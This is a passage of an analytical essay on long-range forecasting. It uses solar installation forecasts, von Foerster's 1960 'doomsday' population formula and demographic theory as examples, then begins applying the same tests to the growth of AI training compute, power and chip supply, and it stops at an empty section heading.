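Solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of total production. If the world had 500 gigawatts of panels, roughly the total at the end of 2018, and added 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years, the total would reach 2,500 gigawatts. That is 2.3 doublings, so panels would cost 40–49% less. Sales would probably not stay flat while the price fell that much.

The agency's five-year forecasts had a similar shape. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that they consistently showed renewable energy growth falling in the first year and then staying at a steady, lower rate, when growth had increased every year for a decade. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reported that the agency had raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 by nearly 40% from a year earlier.

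Koomey also suspected that the agency's model capped the share of solar and wind power to reflect the difficulty of fitting them into grids. That difficulty is real. If a country uses a steady 100 gigawatts and its solar panels average 15% of their full output over the year, 100 gigawatts of panels can meet all its demand on a sunny noon but supply only 15% of its electricity over the year. More panels mostly add to a midday surplus unless someone stores the power, sends it elsewhere or moves demand to the middle of the day.

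Solar supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026), and its share was well above that in some regions. In June 2025 China, the largest market, replaced fixed payments for solar and wind power with competitive auctions. Midday prices collapsed in provinces that already had many panels, and developers put off projects that would no longer earn enough.

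Yearly solar additions now appear to be falling. In the table, the figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe come from RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026), and those from the research firm BloombergNEF come from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The IEA's figures and BloombergNEF's 2030 forecast come from Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The three organisations count differently, so figures are best compared within a column.

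| Year | SolarPower Europe (GW) | BloombergNEF (GW) | IEA (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | – | – |
| 2024 | 595 | – | – |
| 2025 | 664 | 655 | 634 |
| 2026, forecast | 612 | 556 | 547 |
| 2030, forecast | 864 | 658 | 632 |

SolarPower Europe published its forecasts in June, before the full extent of the Chinese slowdown was clear. The other two organisations published theirs in November.

China accounts for the whole fall. On BloombergNEF's figures, additions there drop from 383 to 243 gigawatts, while additions in the rest of the world grow from 272 to 313. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) quotes the firm GlobalData, which blames policy changes in a few large markets and sees no weakness in solar's fundamentals. BloombergNEF thinks that major markets are becoming saturated and that governments are slowing construction in response.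 Friendlier policies could restore the old growth if GlobalData is right, but on BloombergNEF's explanation other countries will have the same trouble as their share of solar rises. The midday glut has already spread to Brazil and much of Europe, which favours BloombergNEF's explanation.

The IEA's latest forecast again predicts little growth, with additions in 2030 almost the same as in 2025. The agency has better evidence this time, because additions are already falling and BloombergNEF's forecast is similar. The LUT researchers, who had criticised the agency for its caution, expected the market to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year between 2025 and 2030, which would require additions to rise by 80% from the 2026 figure.

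Total solar capacity would keep growing quickly even if yearly additions stopped rising. The world passed 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity in early 2026, and *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects another 3,600 gigawatts by 2031. Anyone who says solar power is levelling off should specify whether they mean yearly additions or total capacity.

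### Ignoring a limit and announcing one too early

A forecaster can ignore a limit, or can recognize a real one but expect it to take effect sooner than it does. The 1965 airspeed forecaster would have made the first mistake, and the IEA made the second with solar power. Even after this year's fall, solar additions are about six times the 2035 figure in the agency's 2018 scenario.

The two errors leave opposite patterns in a series of forecasts. When a forecaster ignores a limit, results fall further and further below the forecast, and the forecaster keeps revising it downwards. BloombergNEF's forecast for solar additions in 2026 fell from 753 gigawatts to 649, 584 and then 556, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) and Joule Post. When a forecaster announces a limit too early, results keep exceeding the forecast, and on a graph each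 old forecast bends away below the real curve.

When a falling trend continues, forecasts that it will level off turn out too high. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that declining birth rates would flatten out in countries where they kept falling at the same pace.

A good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go up as down. Ten upward revisions in a row would then happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Such a run suggests that the forecaster is leaving something out, and an outsider can raise the next forecast to correct for the omission without knowing what it is. But this correction can stop working without warning. Raising solar forecasts in 2025 would have made the forecasts for 2026 even worse, although most analysts had underestimated solar growth for nearly two decades.

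Looking for signs of the limit itself is safer. Solar additions rose by 143 gigawatts in 2024 and by only 69 in 2025, which was a warning, but growth can slow for a year or two for many reasons. Midday prices near zero and grid operators switching off panels were better evidence, because a midday surplus would cause both. A claim that a limit will soon take effect is weak if the limit's usual symptoms, such as rising costs, longer waits or unsold output, have not appeared.

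### When another technology takes over

A limit on one technology does not necessarily limit the trend. Suppose each technology follows an S-curve, and every twenty years a new one arrives with a ceiling four times as high. Each technology levels off, but the best performance available doubles about every ten years. An engineer who knows only the present technology could predict its ceiling correctly and still be wrong about the trend.

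Airspeed followed this pattern for a while. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations of engine, ending with ramjets, though the Blackbird had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed. Land speed records for cars did something similar. They had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and soon after the first jet-propelled car they began to rise by 164 mph a year (AI Impacts, 2019).

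The best evidence that a successor technology will arrive is a working version of it. Jet engines had been flying for about two decades before anyone used one to break the land speed record. Sometimes the evidence exists but few people know about it. In 1941 Germany secretly flew a rocket plane a third faster than the official airspeed record. An observer in 1944 who didn't know about that flight might have decided that aircraft were near their limit, because the official record had not changed for five years.

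A successor also has to overcome whatever limit is holding back growth. A cheaper solar panel would do little for a country with too much power at noon, and might add to the surplus. Batteries would help, and the United States had 55.7 gigawatts of them by September 2026. So the price of batteries is a better guide than the price of panels to whether solar additions will start growing quickly again.

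Someone must also be willing to pay for the successor. Faster aircraft existed but had few buyers, while any new source of American oil had a huge market. The successor may also come late. American oil production recovered, but a 1970 forecast that it would keep rising would have been wrong for almost fifty years.

A forecaster can make a rough estimate of the chance of a large change by estimating separately how likely the present technology is to stall and how likely a successor is to arrive in time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the present technology will stall before the trend reaches the level that counts as large, and a 40% chance that, if it does, a successor will carry the trend to that level by the date in the claim. The chance of a large change is then 20% plus 40% of 80%, or 52%. If the chance of a timely successor is only 10%, the total falls to 28%, and if it is 80%, the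 total rises to 84%. Two forecasters who agree about the limits of the present technology can therefore still disagree about whether the change will be large.

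## Combining theories from several fields, with world population as the example

The longer the range of a forecast, the more likely it is to be upset by something outside the forecaster's own subject. An engineer may know enough to forecast next year's solar installations, but solar power in 2060 will also depend on politics, electricity markets and population. Hanson therefore asks for long forecasts to combine theory from several fields. World population shows what can happen when they don't. In 1960, three researchers used one theory and a well-fitted curve to calculate that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

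### The doomsday formula

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual growth equation, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of people and *a* is the growth rate. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because animals in a crowded population compete for food. This produces the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

The paper argued that humans are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. A species that cooperates closely enough is like a single player in a game against nature. More people make a stronger coalition, which reduces dangers and raises living standards, so *a* should rise with *N*.

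In the simplest version, *a* is proportional to *N*, which makes growth hyperbolic. If *a* = *N*/*K* for some constant *K*, then d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*K*. The result is easiest to see from the inverse, 1/*N*, which changes at a rate of

−(d*N*/d*t*)/*N*² = −1/*K*.

The inverse therefore falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when *N* is infinite. If *T* is the number of years left until then, 1/*N* = *T*/*K*, so *N* = *K*/*T*.

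The researchers allowed *T* to have an exponent, in case the effect of cooperation was stronger or weaker than this. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, and least squares gave

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/*T*⁰·⁹⁹,

where *T* counts down to 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The exponent was extremely close to the 1 that the simplest theory predicts, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. (The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.)

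Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date was fairly secure. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

The 4% is a share of calendar time, which is misleading for this curve because the forecast covered much more growth than the data did. By the formula, population rose from about 95 million in the year 0 to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings. It would then double another five times by late 2024, and infinitely many times in the two years that remained.

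### The formula against later counts

The table compares the formula with the UN's current estimates. The last two columns give average growth over the previous ten years, with continuous compounding.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN count (billions) | Growth a year, formula | Growth a year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
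| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

For about thirty years the formula's predictions looked too low. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, though Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population ahead in 1994.

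The growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The change didn't show in the total population for three decades because the total started above the formula's curve and at first grew faster than the curve. In 1990 the formula's totals were still below the actual population, but a comparison of growth rates would have shown that the formula was failing.

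For the start of 2026, the formula gave 205 billion people. For one day before its end date, it gave 62 trillion, or about two square metres of land each. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

A curve like this can be made to fit again by moving the date when it reaches infinity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date than the original and reported that no significant deviation was clearly observable yet. If the other constants stay the same, a curve through the 2010 count reaches infinity in 2036, one through the 2020 count in 2043, and one through the 2026 count in 2048. A date that keeps moving later suggests that the model is missing something, as with the solar forecasts that analysts kept revising in one direction.

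### A real pattern without a reason to stop

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the kind of growth shown by the 1960 curve best describes the first 290 years or so of the industrial era. Growth then switched to a reversed pattern, which has lasted about six decades.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, extended the data back to 10,000 BC and forward to 2023. He found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits the data from about 1700 to 2000, but that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the two thousand years of growth that the 1960 paper treated as one pattern were two periods with different causes.

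Yakovenko then added a constant to stop the curve reaching infinity. His new curve fits the data well and peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The world already appears to have passed that figure, although he used World Bank counts, which run slightly below the UN's. The curve then falls almost exactly as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. For that to happen, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year between 2030 and 2062, whereas births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. The constant doesn't explain why people would have so many fewer children or die so much sooner.

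### The argument in *Science*

Critics objected almost immediately to the forecast's prediction of an infinite population, its lack of a supporting model and what *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* calls the formula's "suspicious simplicity". Some thought the conclusion absurd. In March 1961, *Science* printed several letters, including *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), with a reply from the three researchers.

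It was hard to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the paper. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He defended the paper vigorously, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before the journal told him the letter was a joke. But TIME (1960) reported that he did not expect the population to become infinite, and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble accelerating growth would cause.

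The argument continued into 1962, when the researchers published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A *projection* works out what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast also claims that the assumptions will hold. The original paper's subtitle was a projection, that population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two thousand years. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, complains that demographers use the same distinction to protect themselves, even though everyone who reads their projections treats them as forecasts.

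The paper's one real forecast, made with "considerable confidence", was that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so people would not starve. This has been broadly right so far, and many of the pessimists of the time were wrong. The theory of cooperation did well on people's ability to overcome shortages. It failed because it also assumed that people with better lives would keep multiplying faster and faster.

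### What demography would have added

World population grows by births minus deaths, which is enough to show that the formula could not hold indefinitely. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) points out that population had been growing faster because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because families were having more of them. Growth from this source has a limit, because the death rate can't fall below zero.

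The ceiling on the growth rate can be estimated from what people knew in 1960. According to the paper, halving the birth rate would stop population growth, so births were about twice deaths. Population was growing by about 1.9% a year, so births were about 3.8% of the population and deaths about 1.9%. Even if nobody had died again, growth could not have exceeded about 3.8% a year without a higher birth rate. The formula's growth rate passes that ceiling in about 2001.

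Demographers also had a theory of how birth rates would change. In the *demographic transition*, modernisation first lowers a country's death rate and then, after an interval, its birth rate. Keyfitz credits the standard account to the demographer Frank Notestein, who published it in 1945. Suppose a country has 40 births and 40 deaths a year for every thousand people. If deaths fall to 15 while births stay at 40, the population grows by 2.5% a year. When births also fall to 15, the population stops growing. A curve fitted to data from the middle of this process reflects only the period when growth is speeding up.

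Demographers could predict little about timing from the theory. Deaths and births fell together in France but decades apart elsewhere. Keyfitz notes that a country's later population could be more than twice as large if births start to fall 30 years after deaths do rather than five. At 3% growth, 25 extra years multiply a population by 2.1. The evidence in 1960 was also confusing because birth rates in rich countries had recently risen in the baby boom. A demographer then had good reason to expect growth to start slowing eventually, but not within a few years.

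### Economics and biology

Economics deals directly with the assumption about living standards. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from the year 1 to 1973, world output followed a steeper curve than population, because its formula has *T* squared where the population formula has *T*. Output per person therefore rose roughly in proportion to population. If people had more children as they got richer, growth in population and growth in output per person would have reinforced each other.

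Several economic theories suggest that the opposite happens in the long run. A child who works on the family farm from the age of eight may bring in more than he costs, while one who stays at school until 18 needs fees, clothes and food for ten more years. Keyfitz describes John Caldwell's version of this idea, in which schooling reverses the flow of wealth between generations, so that parents support their children. In Gary Becker's theory, the main cost of a child is the income the mother gives up by staying at home, which grows as women's wages rise.

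Economic theories gave conflicting predictions, however. Richard Easterlin argued that the baby boom happened because young adults in the 1950s belonged to a small generation, found good jobs easily and felt well off compared with their parents. On his theory, another small generation should have more children. In 1982, Keyfitz believed the effect was real but did not know whether women's move into paid work would outweigh it. No second boom on that scale has followed. Rising wages thus push births both up and down, and a forecaster has to know which effect is stronger.

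Biology sets the firmest limit on population growth, but the date it gives is the least useful. If women of childbearing age make up a quarter of the population and each has a child every two years, annual births equal 12.5% of the population, so the population could not grow faster than that even with no deaths. The formula's growth rate passes this limit in about 2019.

| What the forecaster adds to the formula | When the formula must fail |
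|---|---|
| Nothing | November 2026 |
| Biology: a child every two years, and no deaths | about 2019 |
| Bookkeeping: births stay at their 1960 rate, and no deaths | about 2001 |
| Demographic transition: births follow deaths down | earlier, but the theory gives no date |

Babies also take time to grow up, so real populations grow roughly in discrete steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that models of this kind have no infinity when they run in such steps. The simplest version of the 1960 theory, started with 3 billion people in 1960 and run in 25-year steps, gives 6.8 billion for 2010, close to the true figure. But that is mostly luck, because the next step gives 13.2 billion for 2035. Using steps removes the infinity but does not correct the assumption that growth will keep speeding up.

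### A forecast that people can act on

The 1960 paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Nobody built a peoplo-stat, and most couples presumably had fewer children for personal reasons.

Warnings may still have contributed. *Forecasting the Future?*, a reply to a gloomy article by Sir Charles Darwin, describes how some birds have fewer young when food is short, so their numbers adjust without starvation. It argues that humans have even subtler kinds of feedback, including Darwin's article and the reply itself. For example, an alarming forecast may lead a government to pay for family planning clinics.

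This makes failed warnings hard to judge. If the doomsday paper's advice helped to reduce births, that is partly why its forecast failed. But an alarmist can say this about any disaster that doesn't happen, so the claim needs its own evidence, such as births falling sooner in places that acted on the warning. Even then, it wouldn't support the paper's formula, which had no term for how people would respond to reading about it.

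### Falling births and the far future

Most of the worry about population has shifted from growth to decline. According to Origo, the UN expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall. The UN has often predicted that falling birth rates would level off sooner than they did, which suggests that population will be lower than it projects. Beyond a few decades, though, the forecast depends mostly on which theory of birth rates the forecaster believes.

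Dean Spears and Michael Geruso (2025) argue in *After the Spike* that the world is heading for depopulation, a long decline that will not stop by itself. If women average 1.5 births and replacing a generation takes 2.1, each generation is 71% as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations, population halves about every 62 years.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, apply evolutionary theory to world population. Children from large families tend to have slightly larger families, whether because of genes or upbringing. These children make up a growing share of each generation, so the average birth rate should eventually rise.

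A rough example shows how much this could matter. The population starts at 10 billion, and women average 1.5 births each, except in a 1% minority where they average 3. In the third row of the table, all the minority's children also have large families. In the last row, 30% of the minority's children in each generation adopt the majority's lower birth rate.

| Assumption | After 90 years (billions) | After 210 years (billions) | After 390 years (billions) |
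|---|---|---|---|
| Births return to replacement level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone has 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1% have 3, and so do all their descendants | 3.9 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| The same, but 30% of their children switch | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

After 90 years, inheritance hardly affects the total population, which depends mainly on whether births return to replacement level. After 390 years, inheritance makes the difference between a nearly empty world and one with as many people as at the start. The result then depends on what share of the minority's children keep its habits. With 3 births per woman, the minority grows only if more than 70% do.

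Family size varies across the whole population, not just between two groups as in the example, so inheritance could start to matter sooner. But *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) exaggerates the speed when it says that groups with even slightly higher growth can overwhelm the rest in only a few generations. A 1% minority with twice the birth rate of everyone else would become the majority in about seven generations. If the minority has 2.3 births per woman and everyone else has 2.1, however, it would take about 50 generations, or 1,500 years.

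History gives some reason to doubt that groups keep their habits for so long. Catholics in the United States at first had only slightly more children than other people, then many more during the baby boom, but by the mid-1970s the difference had nearly disappeared. Keyfitz calls fixed differences between groups a "thin reed" for a forecast. He also mentions John Grauman's suggestion that people who grew up in homes with three or four children remember the drawbacks and have fewer themselves. That would produce waves in the birth rate and work against the effect Collins and Page describe.

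The prediction that world population will fall over the next century requires one main assumption, that births stay below replacement. The prediction that humanity will shrink to a few million requires a much stronger one, that no group will keep having large families and retaining most of its children as members for hundreds of years. Collins and Page have a good argument against the prediction of a few million and a weaker one against the prediction of a fall over the next century.

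### The case for leaving theory out

In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed studies that compared simple and complex forecasting methods and found that the complex ones generally forecast worse. A theory from another field usually adds complexity, so their finding counts against Hanson's advice.

Keyfitz reached a similar conclusion about population after searching decades of research for anything that would improve a forecast. He had expected the research to help, but he found very little he could use. Many results hold only if everything else stays the same, which it won't. Some relations are true but cover too short a period. Women's stated plans for children, for example, cover about ten years at best, and surveys had failed to predict turning points even within that period.

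Other theories explain births by something even harder to forecast. Births tend to rise in good economic times, for example, but using this to forecast births in 2070 requires a forecast of the economy in 2070. Suppose that doubling incomes cuts births by 30%, and that a forecast of incomes fifty years ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of four. The forecast of births could then be wrong by a factor of two even if the theory is correct. Simply extending the trend in births might be more accurate.

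The motives behind a trend can also change. Keyfitz cites the historian Philippe Ariès, who thought that European couples had small families before the 1930s so that each child could rise in the world, and after the 1960s because children got in the way of the parents' own lives. A model fitted to the earlier period would still have been based on parents' ambition for their children after that had stopped being the main reason for small families.

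The record since 1960 partly supports simple methods. Population grew by an average of about 52 million a year in the 1950s, or 1.9%. Adding 52 million a year from 1960 gives 6.5 billion for 2026, which is about 22% too low. Adding 1.9% a year gives 10.6 billion, which is about 27% too high. Both are respectable results for 66-year forecasts that use no theory.

But the doomsday formula was a simple method too, with only three fitted constants. A researcher who compared forecasts in 1990 would have counted it as evidence for simple methods, since it had been more accurate than the demographers for years. Comparisons like those in Green and Armstrong's review need many forecasts whose outcomes are known, which favours short forecasts. Most trends continue over a short period, so a theory that might have predicted a turning point has little chance to prove useful, while every extra relation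 it contains can add to the error. Turning points are much more likely over a century, and Keyfitz says they matter most, because extrapolation does well enough while births follow a smooth path.

Their finding is therefore good evidence against building an elaborate model of births to predict next year's number, or even the number in ten years. It is weaker evidence about 2150. But it also doesn't show that complex models do better over long periods, and the UN's detailed projections have had persistent errors of their own.

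### Adding a field without adding constants

A forecaster can use a theory to check a formula's forecasts without building the theory into the formula. For population, the estimate of the highest possible birth rate ruled out the doomsday curve from 2019 onwards. This estimate did not need to be fitted to past totals. Physics can rule out some forecasts of energy use in the same way.

Tracking people by age adds few assumptions to a model. Everyone who will be over 40 in 2066 is already alive, so a forecast of their number needs only assumptions about deaths and, for a single country, migration. Separating the young from the old adds many numbers to the model, but nearly all of them come from a census and none has to be adjusted to make the curve fit.

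When a theory needs a new constant, it is better to measure that constant from separate data. For example, the share of children who keep their parents' family size could be estimated from surveys of parents and their grown-up children. Fitting it to world population instead would let errors unrelated to inheritance distort its value.

Running the forecast with and without each theory also helps. If a theory hardly changes the result at the date in the claim, the forecaster can leave it out, as with inheritance in the first 90 years of the example. If it changes the result greatly and two fields disagree, as Collins and Page disagree with a simple forecast of depopulation, reporting both results is more honest than hiding the disagreement in an average.

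A forecaster using this method in 1960 would have started by projecting world population to 2026 with three curves: a straight line, an exponential and the hyperbola. Bookkeeping would have let the forecaster rule out the hyperbola, because births could not have supplied the growth it required after 2001. The forecaster could have inferred from the demographic transition that the exponential was probably too high, but not by how much. The forecast would have been 6.5 to 10.6 billion, probably not near the top of that range.

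## Applying the tests to the growth of AI training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI model. It suits these tests well because it depends on things outsiders can count, such as buildings, chips and power supplies.

### The trend and its missing points

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold a year. The difference compounds, so ten years of sixfold growth would produce 58 times as much compute as ten years of fourfold growth.

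The first two estimates in the table come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the third comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | trained in 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | trained in 2024 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | released in July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Leading closed models of 2026 | 2026 | unknown |

Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, so compute grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so the data lack the most recent points, which are the most likely to show a slowdown.

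At fivefold growth, the largest run would reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The hardware for this exists. Computing power is commonly measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 30% of that speed, one chip does about 10²² operations a year. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so it could complete such a run in four or five months. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done so.

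A claim about this trend also needs to specify how much compute counts as large. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4, or 8.6 doublings from Grok 4. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in spring 2029 and 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, 17 times the study's figure. So someone can accept the study's conclusion and still reject the claim that fivefold growth will last through 2030.

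### Comparable trends

Few things have grown as fast as AI training compute. The 2024 study compared its growth with the peak growth of three other technologies. Mobile phone use doubled each year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015. These periods lasted seven to nine years. Training compute has now grown fivefold a year for about seven years.

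On that basis, the Lindy rule gives the trend a 64% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. The chance is higher if the trend is dated from 2010, since Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year from then until May 2024. But the rule is only a starting point, because a good deal is known about what drives the trend.

People have also predicted a slowdown too early. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advised the field to rely less on increasing compute because it expected growth in compute to slow. According to published estimates, growth has since continued at about the old rate or faster.

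### Spending, better chips and longer runs

A training run can use more compute because the developer spends more on chips, because each dollar buys more computing power, or because the run lasts longer. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in run length at 1.4-fold a year.

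Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, which occupy the chips for more time. Dividing the 3.5-fold growth in cost by the 1.4-fold growth in run length leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending on chips working at the same time.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | Compute growth if this source stops |
|---|---|---|
| More money spent on chips at once | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| More computing power per dollar | 1.49-fold | 3.5-fold |
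| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| All three | 5.2-fold | – |

The product is close to the measured rate of 5, although the three figures cover different periods and the match is partly luck.

Longer training runs will be the first source of compute growth to stop contributing. On the present trend, frontier runs would last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than that are unlikely under current conditions. A developer who spends two years on one run risks losing to a rival who starts a year later with better chips and methods.

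The growth of training compute depends most on spending. If spending stopped growing and training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow only through better chips, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons.

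### Electric power

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

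The sites now under construction imply slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in spring 2028, but a ten-month doubling time would require about 3,800 megawatts by then. Under current plans, the capacity of the largest site doubles about every 17 months. A new project is unlikely to close the gap, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

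Better chips make up some of the difference. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months. It expected a lull until late 2027, then a return to the trend. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, which is about 30% below the fitted line but within the trend's margin of error.

If Hyperion were used for a single training run throughout 2028, it could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or perhaps twice as many with less precise arithmetic. Fivefold growth requires 14 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of that year, so a developer would have to combine two to four sites of Hyperion's size. Companies have linked separate campuses for training, but not yet for the largest runs.

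The gap is much wider by 2030. Colossus 2 gets the computing power of about 1,600 H100s per megawatt. The difference between the seven-month and ten-month doubling times implies that this figure grows by roughly 40% a year, which would bring it to about 7,000 by the end of 2030. The table shows what a year-long run would then need. The lower figures assume less precise arithmetic.

| Training run by the end of 2030 | Chips needed (H100 equivalents) | Power needed |
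|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10 to 20 million | 1.5 to 3 gigawatts |
| 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP (fivefold growth) | 175 to 350 million | 25 to 50 gigawatts |

The smaller run could fit on one large site, but the larger would need as much power as 11 to 22 Fairwaters. Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute EPRI forecast that all AI in the United States will use more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 5, as reported in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. The larger run alone would take at least half of those 50 gigawatts.

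Waiting for a grid connection can delay a site even when the region has enough power. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest proposals avoid this by generating all their own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. That looks slightly too low, since a completed site that falls short still uses some power. If those sites averaged half their planned capacity, the total would be about 37%.

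The discount does not apply to Fairwater or Hyperion in the same way, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started. The discount matters more for 2030, when supply will depend on projects that have only been announced so far. Proposed power doubled in 2025 and stayed at about that level in the first half of 2026. If proposals have stopped growing, construction may stop growing a couple of years later.

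### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the chip supply, so the share of the world's chips needed for the largest run doubles every year. Training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s running for a year, or roughly 0.4% of the world's AI computing power at the time. If both trends continued, the largest run would need 4% by the end of 2028, 18% by the end of 2030 and all of it by about 2033.

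For a few years, developers can manage this by moving chips to training from other work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. But a company that doubles the share of its chips used for training has fewer left to serve paying customers, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

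Supply could also speed up. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One quarter is too short to establish a new trend. Memory had kept pace until recently, at least by one measure. In March 2026 Epoch AI found that the total speed at which AI chips could move data in and out of memory was growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power, though a shortage could have developed since then.

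### Training data and communication delays

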